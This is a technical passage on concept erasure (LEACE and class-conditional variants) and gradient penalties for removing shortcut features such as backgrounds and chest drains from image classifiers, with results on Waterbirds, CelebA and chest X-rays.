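One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss at the group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, a constant prediction can therefore do just as well as the classifier.

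LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It is the linear transformation (plus a constant) that makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. It whitens the embedding, projects out the direction of the mean difference, and reverses the whitening. For an attribute with two values, this simplifies to

z′ = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the two means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings. The fraction is the output of a least-squares probe, up to scale. LEACE therefore uses the filter to estimate how much of the attribute an embedding contains, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

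The difference d is pooled across classes, so LEACE also has the class-composition problem. For balanced labels with correlation ρ, let u′ and v′ be the class and attribute directions after erasure. LEACE sets the pooled attribute difference, v′ + ρu′, to zero, so v′ = −ρu′. The attribute therefore still moves the embedding within each class unless erasure has also removed the class difference.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises for any two associated binary labels, and they found it with four image networks and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. LEACE left attributes readable within the classes in every network. The more strongly two attributes were associated, the more test results on the pooled data differed from those within the classes.

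Their own variant instead removes the mean differences within each class. When the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, this variant recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE.

In the training set of Fel and colleagues, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. LEACE fitted to erase the background on those images would therefore also remove every linear difference between the two kinds of bird. Like the penalty, erasure needs other data, such as the pairs.

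When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9 and trained the whole network, the mean embeddings no longer differed by background, but the embeddings still encoded it. At that block, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 for detecting the background, and a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two more blocks, linear probes could detect the background again.

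The information had survived in the covariances. A small example shows how this can work. Let b be +1 for water and −1 for land, let c be a core coordinate that is symmetric around zero and independent of b, and let the embedding be (c, bc). Both coordinates average zero on either background, so no linear classifier can recover b. But the points lie on a line with slope +1 for water and slope −1 for land. A few ReLU units in the next layer can compute

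|c + bc| − |c − bc| = 2|c|b,

which is positive for water and negative for land.

An untrained network can already contain such a code. In small residual networks with random weights, Fel and colleagues deleted a feature's linear trace and found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the feature with an R² of about 0.95. Recovering a feature with a nonlinear probe after LEACE is therefore weak evidence that the network has adapted to the deletion. Evidence that later layers use the code would be better.

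They tested this by training a small network and repeatedly deleting the current direction of an unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

| Interval between deletions | R² of a linear probe | Accuracy just after a new deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 80% |

With the longer intervals, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding of the unwanted feature along the direction that carried the core features. The next deletion removed part of the core features as well, which explains why accuracy fell below 65.2%. With the shorter intervals, the network switched to a nonlinear code that the deletions did not affect, and used the unwanted feature almost as well as before. These results come from one run per interval. In a related experiment with five runs, an interval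 of 20 steps also led to the nonlinear code, so the threshold depends on the details of training.

When they removed the nonlinear layer after the deletion, the network could not use the code and its accuracy fell to chance. So very frequent refreshing can push a feature into a form that linear methods miss, as long as later layers are nonlinear.

### The cosine between bird and background during training

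The linear model predicts that a rebuilt background encoding will lie close to the direction of the core features. Fel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by measuring the cosine between the mean differences for bird and background. When they applied LEACE at the last layer and refitted it at every step, the cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2.

They measured the embeddings before the erasure, but the head, which they describe as linear, received them afterwards. So the cosine rose even in networks whose heads had no linear access to the background. With the gradient × input penalty, it increased during training in the ResNet-50, but in DINOv2 it peaked at 0.36 and then fell to nearly zero as the background became harder to read. A change in this cosine can therefore reflect how training changed the embedding without indicating how much the head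 relies on the background.

Fel and colleagues also conclude that LEACE produced no nonlinear code at the last layer, because a nonlinear probe was never more than 0.004 better than a linear one. But the linear probe already had an AUROC above 0.96 before the erasure, which left little room for improvement. Comparing probes on the erased embeddings would be a better test.

### Dependence on paired images

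The training set has no images that contradict the shortcut, but half of the images in the 64 pairs do, so the method uses such images, though without their class labels. Anyone with these pairs could also label the images and fit a new head, as in DFR, or train the network to give both images in a pair the same score. The main comparisons are with ERM, training on balanced data, and methods that erase the background, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the penalty and how much from having the pairs.

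Pairs are easy to make for Waterbirds because its images are already composites. For CelebA, each pair would require two photographs that differ only in the person's sex. An image editor could produce approximate pairs, but any change it made to hair or makeup would become part of the measured direction.

Fel and colleagues tried unpaired images in detecting collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a chest drain, which is visible in the X-ray. In their 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They estimated the drain direction as a difference of means over 600 other X-rays, 150 for each combination of disease and drain.

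ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a head trained on balanced data. Penalties along the drain direction closed most of this gap. The comparison is imprecise because the test set has only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The experiment also used a frozen backbone, so it did not test whether reliance on the drain would return along another direction.

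In a second version, a language model chose the features to penalise. It rated how likely each of 120 sparse autoencoder features was to be a shortcut, based on X-rays that strongly activated the feature. Fel and colleagues then ranked the 600 X-rays by the activity of the chosen features, separately for patients with and without the disease, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. Several penalties based on these comparisons matched or outperformed balanced training.

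This version computed the direction without drain labels, but it still depended on the balanced set. If every patient with the disease had a drain, ranking those patients could not separate images with a drain from those without one.

The best results came from penalising a subspace of several directions instead of one. A single average direction can miss part of the shortcut, because drains vary in position and course, and the chosen features also included other cues, such as electrode leads and text at the image border.

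Sparse autoencoder features selected by a person can also replace image pairs. Fel and colleagues did this with a frozen DINOv3 network and ImageNet photographs of chainsaws, training one head to rely on the saw and another on the wood. Masking the saw lowered the saw head's score by about 63%, and masking the wood raised it. Masking the wood lowered the wood head's score by about 75%, and masking the saw barely changed it. Masking the input tests reliance directly, so this is good evidence that the penalties worked. However, the method works only if a feature corresponds to the shortcut and someone recognises it.

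Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a penalty that needs neither pairs nor shortcut labels. They train an autoencoder meant to give each factor of variation its own coordinate, and add noise to each coordinate in proportion to its correlation with the class label. When the noise is small, this approximately penalises the classifier's squared sensitivity to each coordinate, weighted by the squared correlation. They assume that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than core features do.

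Their weighting also penalises the core feature whenever that feature predicts the label. In the two-dimensional example with perfect correlation, the attribute coordinate correlates with the class at 0.89 and the core coordinate at 0.71, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.5. Increasing the noise lowers the worst-group error of a least-squares head from 91%, but never below 36%. A penalty along the known attribute direction can bring it close to 16%.
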